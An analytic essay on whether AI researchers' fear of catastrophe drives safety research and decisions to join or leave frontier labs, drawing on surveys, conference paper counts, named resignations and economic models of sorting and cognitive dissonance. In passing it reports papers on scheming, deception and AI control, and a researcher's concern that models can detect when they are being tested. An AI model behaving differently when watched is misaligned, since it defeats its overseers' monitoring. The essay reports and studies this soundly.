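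Most of the safety researchers came through one Cambridge fellowship, which makes it particularly hard to tell whether their worry or their knowledge came first. To find out, Field would have needed to question the fellows before they applied, along with similar people who never applied.

### Expecting AGI and wanting it quickly

Researchers can fear powerful AI only if they think it is possible. In O'Donovan and colleagues' London survey, 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their biggest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it was inevitable. The latter group was more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%).

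The believers were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Across the whole sample, 29% agreed and about 40% disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025).

These findings may describe different people. If 100 researchers think AGI is inevitable and five of them name existential risk as their main worry, the other 95 can want rapid development without contradicting themselves. The believers as a group would then be both more fearful and more eager than the non-believers, even if all five wanted to slow down.

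Some individual researchers may also hold both views. A researcher who expects AI to become very capable has more to hope for and more to fear. She might want it to cure diseases soon enough to help her parents. She might also reason that if AGI is coming anyway, careful developers should build it first. If so, she might put more effort into making AI safe while opposing any attempt to delay it.

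Researchers can expect powerful AI without wanting it quickly. The safety researchers in Field's study were more inclined than academics or people in industry to think that existing methods could produce AGI, but most of them wanted to build it "eventually, but not soon". Whether researchers who expect AGI want to speed up or slow down its development seems to depend on how controllable they think it will be.

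### How much safety research gets done

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the most up-to-date count of safety papers. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The share of papers about safety grew from 0.3% to 8.3%.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
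|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Other counts differ because they include different papers. Georgetown University researchers found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12%. The conference count best matches the surveys because the AI Impacts team and Zhang and colleagues recruited respondents from many of the same conferences.

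The count still uses a narrower definition of safety than the surveys did. The language model put fairness, truthfulness and explainability in separate categories, though a survey respondent could reasonably have counted them as safety. The count also leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears. The true share of effort could therefore be somewhat higher than 8.3%.

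The 70% is a share of researchers and the 8.3% is a share of papers, so the gap between them doesn't show that most researchers who support safety work are hypocrites. If 70% of researchers spent a tenth of their time on safety and the rest spent none, safety would make up 7% of the field's work. Some supporters may also be right to leave the work to others, just as someone can want more spending on cancer research without becoming an oncologist.

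In 2023, when 70% of surveyed researchers asked for more safety research, it made up 1.5% of accepted papers. That share has since grown more than fivefold, so some of those respondents may now think that safety gets enough attention, but only a newer survey could show how many.

### Did worry cause the growth?

Safety's share of papers quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. If rising fear of catastrophe had caused this, fear should have risen first, but the median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys did not change between 2022 and 2023. Fear may have grown among a minority without changing the median, or grown after October 2023, but there are other plausible explanations for the increase in safety's share.

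One explanation is that language models gave safety researchers something to study. Before 2022, researchers who wanted to test whether an AI would deceive its users had few systems to test. After ChatGPT was released, doctoral students could run experiments on capable models, and the results were of immediate practical interest because millions of people were using such models.

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The post estimates that it missed about 10% of such connections, which would not change the result much. Many of the newcomers may worry about AI, but they did not necessarily enter the field through institutions built by worried people.

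Judging by the papers' topics, writing a conference paper on safety is also weak evidence that a researcher expects a catastrophe. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 457 are about training models to behave as intended, and 584 are about attacks on models, including red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and resist abuse, whether or not its engineers fear extinction. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and nine are about control, or keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Worried researchers may publish such work elsewhere.

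### From accepting an argument to changing a project

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, some of whom heard the arguments about AI risk for the first time. Gates chose nearly all of them because they had submitted papers to major conferences. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety. Few people accepted it, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people. Field later drew the nine survey statements from these interviews.

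About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to make a profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The argument was that designers might fail to specify these goals precisely enough for the system to pursue them exactly as intended, and that a highly intelligent system pursuing slightly different goals could be dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded to this argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation, although some of them also raised objections. Those who objected said, for example, that developers would solve such problems as part of their normal work, that testing would catch them, or that human employees have alignment problems too.

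Far fewer wanted to work on the problem. Gates asked 55 of the researchers, and 13 were potentially interested. The true proportion was probably lower, since Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

The others gave reasons that had little to do with how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Some said the problem was not theirs to solve because they had other skills, interests and priorities. Some felt too far from the cutting edge to contribute, and others wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. There were plenty of examples by 2026, so that last group might now answer differently.

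According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers five or six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to following people from belief to action, and it suggests that most changes of belief do not lead to changes at work. But some of those changes of belief may have been small. Both questions were yes-or-no, so the 51% could include people who had become slightly more interested in the subject as well as people who had become frightened, and the "new actions" could range from reading a paper to starting a research programme. The researchers were also reporting to the person who had interviewed them, and some may have said yes to be kind.

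Gates had no comparison group either, and some of the researchers would have changed their views or their work in those months anyway. If Gates had interviewed a randomly chosen half of them about something else, such as university funding, any extra safety work among the half who heard the arguments would have been good evidence that the arguments had an effect. Even so, 15% is high for a single conversation. In Field's study, five minutes of reading produced no change distinguishable from chance.

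Training programmes are a much stronger version of the same treatment. MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety, led 48 of the conference papers in the 2026 count, more than any other organisation. Its fellows evidently do safety research during the programme, but those who stay in safety afterwards already cared enough to apply and might have entered the field anyway. To learn whether the programme changes careers, someone would have to compare where its graduates work several years later with where applicants who only just missed a place work.

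### Curiosity, pay and somebody else's job

Interviews at the University of Warwick suggest why researchers may not act on their worries. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields. The journal received the paper in January 2021, so the interviews predate ChatGPT. They were mostly about how to govern dangerous research, but what the interviewees said about their motives applies to safety research too.

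Curiosity was the strongest motive. One senior AI researcher preferred building technology and would rather not think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". Another AI researcher said that computer scientists know someone will have to build institutions to control their creations, but think of this as "somebody else's job". A third interviewee thought the pleasure of discovery was so strong that scientists would find a reason to continue almost any line of research, however dangerous.

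Someone with this temperament could still do safety research if it offered interesting technical problems. This might help explain the popularity of interpretability, which lets researchers take apart a mysterious object and see how it works. If so, the number of people who do safety research would depend as much on the supply of interesting problems as on how worried researchers are.

Pay and prestige also mattered. Several interviewees said technical work paid best and so attracted the best problem-solvers. One described people with technical skills who went to Washington to work on policy and then returned to California for the salaries. Another, in biotechnology, said funders neglected a useful safety question because they preferred "sexier" research and the work could be very boring.

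Many interviewees said that they cared about the dangers but their colleagues did not. Nathan and Hyams suggest that people who agree to such an interview may be unusually concerned, or that scientists may care more than they admit to one another. The second explanation fits the surveys, in which most researchers wanted more safety research. Researchers who wrongly believe they are in a minority might hesitate to propose a safety project to a supervisor who would welcome it.

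The interviewees also tended to be most critical of neighboring fields. A specialist in DNA synthesis, for example, was amazed that protein designers had no comparable safety norms. An AI researcher might likewise think the real danger comes from another team, company or country, and so be very worried but see no reason to change her own work.

A few interviewees mentioned effective altruism as a force in the other direction. One AI researcher said that people in or near the movement often stick with governance questions because they are organised about their goals and values. Such a movement can offer people grants and jobs as well as make them worry, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the worry.

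### Why safety work can look best to moderate pessimists

Even a researcher who cared only about reducing the chance of catastrophe, and not about pay, prestige or curiosity, would not necessarily do more safety research if she were more worried. She would judge the value of that research by multiplying the size of the risk by the fraction of it that the research would remove.

If a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a safety research programme would remove a tenth of it, she expects the programme to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If she puts the risk at 30%, removing a tenth lowers it by 3 points. But a researcher who puts the risk at 95% probably thinks alignment is extremely hard, so she might expect the same programme to remove only a thousandth of the risk, or just under 0.1 points. Safety research would then look about as useful to her as it does to someone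 who puts the risk at 1%, and far less useful than it does to someone who puts it at 30%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the figure of a thousandth, which is only an assumption. A less extreme assumption is that the programme cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever they were before. A 30% risk means odds of 3 to 7, and cutting them to 2.7 to 7 lowers the risk to 27.8%.

| Estimated risk | Gain if the programme removes a tenth of the risk (a thousandth at 95%) | Gain if it cuts the odds by a tenth |
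|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 30% | 3 points | 2.2 points |
| 95% | Just under 0.1 points | 0.5 points |

For a small cut in the odds, the gain is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the estimated risk. The gain is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p moves toward 0% or 100%. The moderate pessimist still has the most reason to do safety research, but the extreme pessimist now has about five times as much as the optimist.

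Which assumption is better depends on why someone is so pessimistic. One person may put the risk at 95% because she thinks that no known method could control an AI much more intelligent than its makers, and that none will be found in time. More research would seem almost pointless to her, so she would have little reason to make a career of it. Another may have the same P(doom) because he thinks that good methods are within reach but that companies in a race won't stop to use them. Research that made those methods easier to use could then remove a good deal of the risk, which would give him a reason to choose safety work.

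Someone who despairs of alignment and thinks that superintelligent AI would almost certainly be catastrophic still has a reason to work on safety, because she can try to stop people from building it. Suppose she thinks a political campaign has a 1% chance of preventing this permanently, and is sure that somebody will build it otherwise. The campaign would lower her estimate of the risk by 0.95 percentage points, ten times the gain from technical research in the pessimistic version above.

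The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had spent most of its history on technical alignment research, made this kind of move in January 2024, when it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. This fits the argument well, but it is only one case. Politicians had also become more interested in AI after the release of ChatGPT, which made policy work more promising even for people who were hopeful about alignment.

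The safety leaders who met in February 2026 fit the argument less well. Their median risk estimate of 25% is in the range where technical research should look most useful, yet they were much more eager to see additional resources go to advocacy and policy than to technical research. They may have thought policy work was more neglected, so a move from technical work to policy does not necessarily mean that someone has lost hope in alignment.

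A low P(doom) can be just as ambiguous. One researcher might say 5% because she thinks AI is naturally easy to control, in which case safety research would achieve little. Another might say 5% because she expects thousands of people to work hard on safety, and would say 30% if she thought they would all stop. The second researcher would have a strong reason to support safety research, since her low estimate depends on it. A survey could distinguish the two by asking each respondent to estimate the risk with the amount of safety research they expect, and again with twice as much.

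## Who joins, stays at and leaves frontier labs

Suppose five AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. A frontier lab offers each of them a job, and the three who put the risk below 15% accept. The average estimate is now about 5% inside the lab and 35% outside it. A survey would show lab staff to be far less worried than the researchers outside, although none of the five has changed their estimate.

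In practice, the sorting is looser, because people also take jobs for the pay, the city or the colleagues. If the researcher at 10% turned the job down to stay near her family, and the one at 20% accepted because he had a mortgage, the averages would be about 9% and 30%, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

### How employers end up with like-minded staff

In this example the researchers did all the choosing. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) presents an economic model in which employers choose too. People in the model disagree about which decisions will turn out well. A manager prefers to hire someone who will make the decisions she thinks are right (screening), and a job seeker prefers a firm whose decisions he thinks are right (self-sorting). Staff also learn from the same projects, which the manager picked, so their beliefs may converge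 further after they join.

Suppose the head of a lab is 80% sure that the best way to make AI safe is to release models early and fix problems as they appear. She needs someone to decide when models are ready for release. As she sees it, a candidate who shares her view has an 80% chance of following the right policy, and a candidate who holds the opposite view has a 20% chance. The second candidate would have to be much more skilled to get the job. He might not want it anyway, since he would be surrounded by decisions he thought were wrong. Neither of them would have much reason to care about this disagreement if the job were to maintain the office network.

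Van den Steen finds that shared beliefs are stronger among more important employees. They also grow stronger as a firm ages and succeeds, provided that its staff have real decisions to make and its manager has strong views. These shared beliefs persist despite turnover. If a researcher resigns from a lab because she disagrees with its approach, the same manager chooses her successor, probably someone who agrees with it.

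The model also implies that when a firm with a strong shared culture does well, the success may have produced the culture rather than the reverse. So if the labs whose staff believed most firmly in AGI are now ahead, this doesn't prove that the belief helped them.

### Why a lab may attract worried people

The shared belief in the model need not be that AI is safe. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Joe Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. If they hire people who agree with them, they will hire people who take the risk seriously, at least for senior jobs.

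Researchers' own choices about where to work can have the same effect. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to join a company that is trying to build it, and probably thinks the risk is low because AGI is so far off. A researcher might also join a lab because she expects AGI soon, fears it, and thinks she could make it safer there.

The same five researchers could also sort differently. Suppose the one at 1% doubts that AGI will ever arrive and stays at her university, while the one at 50% joins the lab's safety team. The researchers at 5% and 10% also join, and the one at 20% stays away. The average is now about 22% inside the lab and 10.5% outside. Again, no one has changed their mind, but sorting has made the people in the lab about twice as worried, on average, as those outside it.

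Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, fits this second version. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger used to manage Benton, who writes that he has worked on these problems for almost a decade, which is longer than Anthropic has existed. Benton's job there therefore can't have been what first made him concerned.

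His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI systems, publicly said much the same and added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, sorting could explain this pattern in two ways. Senior staff tend to have joined earlier, when jobs at AI labs appealed mainly to people who already took AGI seriously, and later recruits may have come for the salary and prestige. Or managers may have been pickier about the beliefs of people they put in charge, as in Van den Steen's model. But senior staff also see more of what unreleased models can do, which could have made them more worried after they joined. Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues rather than survey results, so it isn't clear how strong the pattern is.

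Labs may also differ from one another. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). This is one man's comparison, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. But it suggests that averaging across labs could hide a good deal of sorting, with the more worried researchers choosing the lab with a reputation for caution.

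Industry respondents in Field's survey were less concerned, but that doesn't necessarily mean people at frontier labs are unconcerned, because most AI companies are not frontier labs. Industry also includes engineers who build product recommendations for retailers, and they are unlikely to have chosen that work because they expect superintelligence.

### What lab staff and academics told interviewers

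In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that can do AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). They had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, defined here as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such labs, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

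Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make all the other risks worse. For example, faster AI progress could increase the danger from AI-designed viruses. In 17 interviews, participants worried that regulators, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

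Many of the same people doubted that progress would explode. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons for scepticism, such as shortages of computing power or data. Since there were 25 participants, at least 11 must have had such doubts and still ranked automated AI research among the worst risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Lab staff and academics disagreed most about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path, in which models get steadily better at coding and then at the rest of AI research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. A doctoral student doubited that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly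 because even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will do that. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The four former lab researchers had mixed views.

Participants at the labs offered sorting as one explanation, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier labs. One participant said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots, and another said they might lose funding. Lab researchers, by contrast, said their leaders raised such scenarios themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them. This difference may explain the sorting, since it gives academics who want to spend their careers on the subject good reason to move to a lab, and those who find it silly good reason to stay.

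Another explanation, from a former lab researcher, is that people inside the labs had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out false, which would mean they changed their minds after joining. More sceptical participants noted that labs depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate. That might explain labs' announcements better than it explains what their researchers said in anonymous interviews, though people can come to believe their employer's pitch. Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so the interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes.

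The figure of 20 out of 25 is also a poor guide to AI researchers in general. The team found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from the MATS safety fellowship. The team looked for dissenters, but even a dissenter who has published on a subject probably thinks it matters. Another 157 people declined or did not reply. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts comparing labs with universities. The difference between the seven lab researchers and the nine academics is suggestive, but a few different volunteers could have changed it.

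Deep belief may not be required to build advanced AI, either. A professor from China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies care mostly about applications and making money, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. If he is right, these companies would attract different researchers from those who move to San Francisco.

### Should a worried researcher take the job?

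Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. This supports the main argument for working at a lab, which is access. If labs don't release their most capable models, safety researchers outside will have to study weaker ones. Lab researchers also have more computing power and can talk to the people who trained the models. If they find a way to make a model safer, they can propose it for the next version.

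A careful lab might also influence its rivals. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safety measures to more capable models. Its example seems to have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published comparable frameworks within about a year. On this view, even a salesperson at the most careful company might reduce the risk, as long as she has correctly judged which company that is.

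The main argument against joining a frontier lab is that most jobs there help it build more powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe. Engineers who scale up training do this directly, but people who sell the product or raise money do it as well. Safety researchers can do it too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and so probably brought more money into the race. Some people who favour a pause in AI development conclude that nobody should contribute to progress until there is a plan for making the results safe.

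A worried researcher who turns down a job at a lab probably makes some difference, despite the common reply that somebody else will take it. Labs pay very high salaries because good researchers are scarce, so the replacement is presumably a bit worse. The reply also applies to the good that a safety researcher does. If her replacement would be 90% as good, taking the job adds only a tenth of what she seems to achieve. A researcher's outlook matters more if the job involves judgment. Two engineers may write equally good code, but if the job includes deciding whether a strange test result should delay a launch, it matters whether the lab hires the worried one.

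These arguments show why a person's P(doom) may not predict where she works. Let *p* be her estimate of the risk, *s* the fraction of it that her work at the lab would remove, and *h* the fraction that her work would add by speeding the lab up. Taking the job then changes the risk by *p*(*h* − *s*).

Suppose a researcher considering a job at a frontier lab puts the risk of extinction at 20%, and thinks her work there would remove three parts in 100,000 of that risk and add one. Taking the job would then lower the risk by four in a million, saving about 32,000 lives on average. If she put the risk at 5%, taking the job would lower it by one in a million, saving about 8,000 lives. She should take the job at either level of risk, unless she thinks she would add three parts and remove one, in which case she should turn it down at either level.

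So her estimate of the risk determines how much is at stake, while her opinion of the lab and of her own role there determines whether she should join. A rise in fear might lead people who trust their lab to work harder and people who distrust it to resign. The less worried would be more likely to go wherever the pay or the research suits them. (The variables aren't fully independent, since someone who thinks alignment is hopeless will have a high *p* and an *s* close to zero.)

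In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work at the companies does not slow the race enough, since it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. In terms of the formula, he thinks *s* is smaller and *h* is larger than safety staff suppose.

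Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he told readers that it lacked time and "people like you". Recruiting doesn't weaken his argument, and he presumably founded LawZero because he already believed it. But the jobs do change the choice he was offering, because a well-funded nonprofit could give a safety researcher some of what she would lose by leaving a lab. Two years earlier, she might have had to do without large-scale computing.

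If many people followed his advice, worried researchers would end up outside the labs and unworried ones inside, as in the first version of the five-researcher example. Bengio might answer that the labs already have plenty of worried staff and are racing anyway. The strength of that answer depends on how much such staff can change from the inside and on how many leave at once. A lab can replace one alignment researcher in a few months, but it might have to delay a launch if most of its safety team left in the same week.

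### Leaving

The best-known earlier departures were from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had been losing out to products, and joined Anthropic later that month. A count of departures from OpenAI would include him as a worried researcher who left, though his move didn't change the number of people working at frontier labs.

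Until that spring, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Some people who left quietly before then may have been as alarmed as Leike.

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

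Coxon gave up his stock when he left Anthropic. Employees have to stay for six months to receive it, and he left after four, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their labs for years and had presumably already received their stock. Because researchers may time their departures around stock grants, the date of a resignation is hard to interpret. A researcher who loses faith in her employer in March may stay until she receives a large block of shares in September, and outside observers may then attribute her resignation to something that happened in August.

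Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was also troubled that models can now detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. So he resigned as much because of what he expected from his employer as because of what he expected from AI. His job also fits the formula, since a pretraining researcher makes models more capable and does little to make them safer. If he takes the risk seriously at all, *h* is likely to be larger than *s*.

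David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he said that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, The News International, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

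Robinson had also led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules for dangerous capabilities, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). Yet he blamed the company's culture rather than a gap in its rules. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He thought this approach was unsuitable for building AI that might be smarter than people and might not follow their instructions. He wanted the labs to operate like airlines or nuclear plants, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human mistake does not become a disaster.

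His case gives some support to Bengio's complaint. A safety report describes for the public what a company tested before launching a model, and the company also needs to finish it before the launch. Someone who writes twelve of these reports might conclude that he made the launches safer or that he helped them go ahead. Most likely he did some of both, though even he would find it hard to judge how much of each.

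Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, shortly before Coxon resigned. He too thinks that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than people, and that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. But he stayed in the field, announcing that he would join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. He chose to do so because he thought governments would not find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. A tally of lab safety staff would count his move as a loss, even though he was moving his safety work to an organisation where he thought it would achieve more.

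### Staying with the same fears

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. He wrote that the company does not have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one, but that he believes it is trying its best. The research scientist Neel Nanda also stayed at his lab, Google DeepMind. He put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

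Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, has given a higher figure. In October 2026, he put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, as EconoTimes reports in *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three*. These figures don't show that people leave once their estimate passes some point between 10% and 33%, because Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums and their best guesses could be as high as Turner's. We also can't tell from Turner's estimate alone why he left.

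Their jobs explain their decisions better than their numbers do. Hubinger works on alignment and Nanda on interpretability, so each can reasonably think that his work removes more risk than it adds. But Robinson and Benton also worked on safety, and they left. The difference between them and Hubinger seems to be their judgment of where a safety researcher can do the most good, and people with the same evidence and fears can disagree about that.

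Whether researchers stay may also depend on when they expect the danger to come. Hubinger thinks that the risks from current models are low and that the danger lies in future ones, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Someone who believes this can work on today's models in good conscience and plan to leave if a later one looks too dangerous. But each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so it may never be obvious when to leave.

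Some people who left have tried to explain why others stayed. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in something terrible if they continue. In a remark to Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to do their own part of the work safely. Both men knew the staff they were describing, but both had also just decided to quit, and that decision is easier to live with if they believe the people who stayed were stuck.

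Money could be a simpler explanation. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan, so some employees stood to become very rich if they stayed. Hubinger, at least, chose the field before people could make a fortune in it. For most of the others, outsiders can't tell whether they stay out of conviction or for shares that have yet to vest, and the employees themselves may not always be sure.

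### Why resignations don't give a rate

Public resignations are a very skewed sample of departures. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he published it, but when a researcher leaves because her partner has found a job in another city, few people outside the company hear about it.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are worried. Over a year, 30 of the worried researchers and 70 of the other 700 leave. Both groups leave at the same rate, 10%, so the worried share of the lab is still 30%. If five of the worried leavers publish warnings and none of the others do, newspaper readers will get the impression that worried people are abandoning the lab.

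To find out whether worried staff are more likely to leave than unworried staff, a researcher would need to know how many of each worked at the lab at the start of the year and how many of each had left by the end. Public letters give some indication of how many are worried. More than a thousand current employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, far more than have resigned with a public warning, so most worried staff evidently stay for at least a while. But most unworried staff stay too, and the letter can't show which group is more likely to leave.

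Hiring may matter more than either. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so most of his colleagues had arrived since early 2023. If the lab with 300 worried researchers out of 1,000 hires another 2,000 people, and only a tenth of them are worried, the worried share falls from 30% to about 17%, even if nobody resigns. If instead ten worried researchers resigned and published warnings, and the lab hired nobody, the share would fall only to 29.3%.

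## How a job can change beliefs about risk

A job can change a person's beliefs about risk, through what she learns there or through motivated reasoning. An engineer's shares, friendships and reputation come to depend on the frontier lab she works for, so she has reasons to hope that its work is safe, and that hope may distort her beliefs. Hiring and resignations can also leave a lab with unusually worried or relaxed staff, even if nobody's beliefs change.

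The classic economic model of this kind of distortion is about factory workers. George Akerlof and William Dickens published it in 1982 in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I chose a job that could kill me".

### Why a worker may prefer not to know

Akerlof and Dickens assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and tend to keep a belief once they have chosen it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Dickens taught, writes in *The Contributions of William T. Dickens* that under these assumptions, fully rational people deliberately choose to be irrational because it spares them an unpleasant emotion.

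Suppose a worker has just taken a job at a chemical plant, where there is a 10% chance of an accident that would lower her wellbeing by 100 units. Before the accident could happen, a safety device that removes the risk completely will go on sale, at a price equivalent to 5 units of wellbeing. Until then, if she admits that the job is dangerous, she will live with fear, which will lower her wellbeing by 8 units. If she tells herself that the job is safe, she will feel no fear, but she will also see no reason to buy the device.

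| | She faces the facts | She denies the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 8 | 0 |
| Safety device | 5 | 0 |
| Expected loss from an accident | 0 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
| Total cost | 13 | 10 |

She prefers denial because she loses less by it, so she goes without the device. Even if she foresaw this beforehand, she would take the job as long as it paid at least 10 more than a safe one.

If the accident would cost her 200 and her fear stays the same, denial costs 20 and facing the facts still costs 13, so she faces the facts and buys the device. If her fear also doubles, facing the facts costs 16 + 5 = 21, slightly more than denial, so she still prefers denial. Higher stakes make people more realistic only if their fear doesn't grow as fast, and it is hard to say whether it would when the possible loss is human extinction.

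A law that made everyone use the device would leave the worker better off, because she would pay 5 and could go on believing that the job was safe. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of reasoning to argue for safety regulation. Similarly, compulsory safety tests at AI companies could protect people even if the engineers who ran the tests thought they were pointless.

### What workers in dangerous jobs actually believe

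Most workers in dangerous jobs know their jobs are dangerous. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a study of 496 workers in which the share who called their job dangerous rose with their industry's injury rate. That share was 24% in the safest industries, such as making women's coats. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier study by Viscusi that had a similar result and also found that workers who saw risks in their jobs received extra pay for them.

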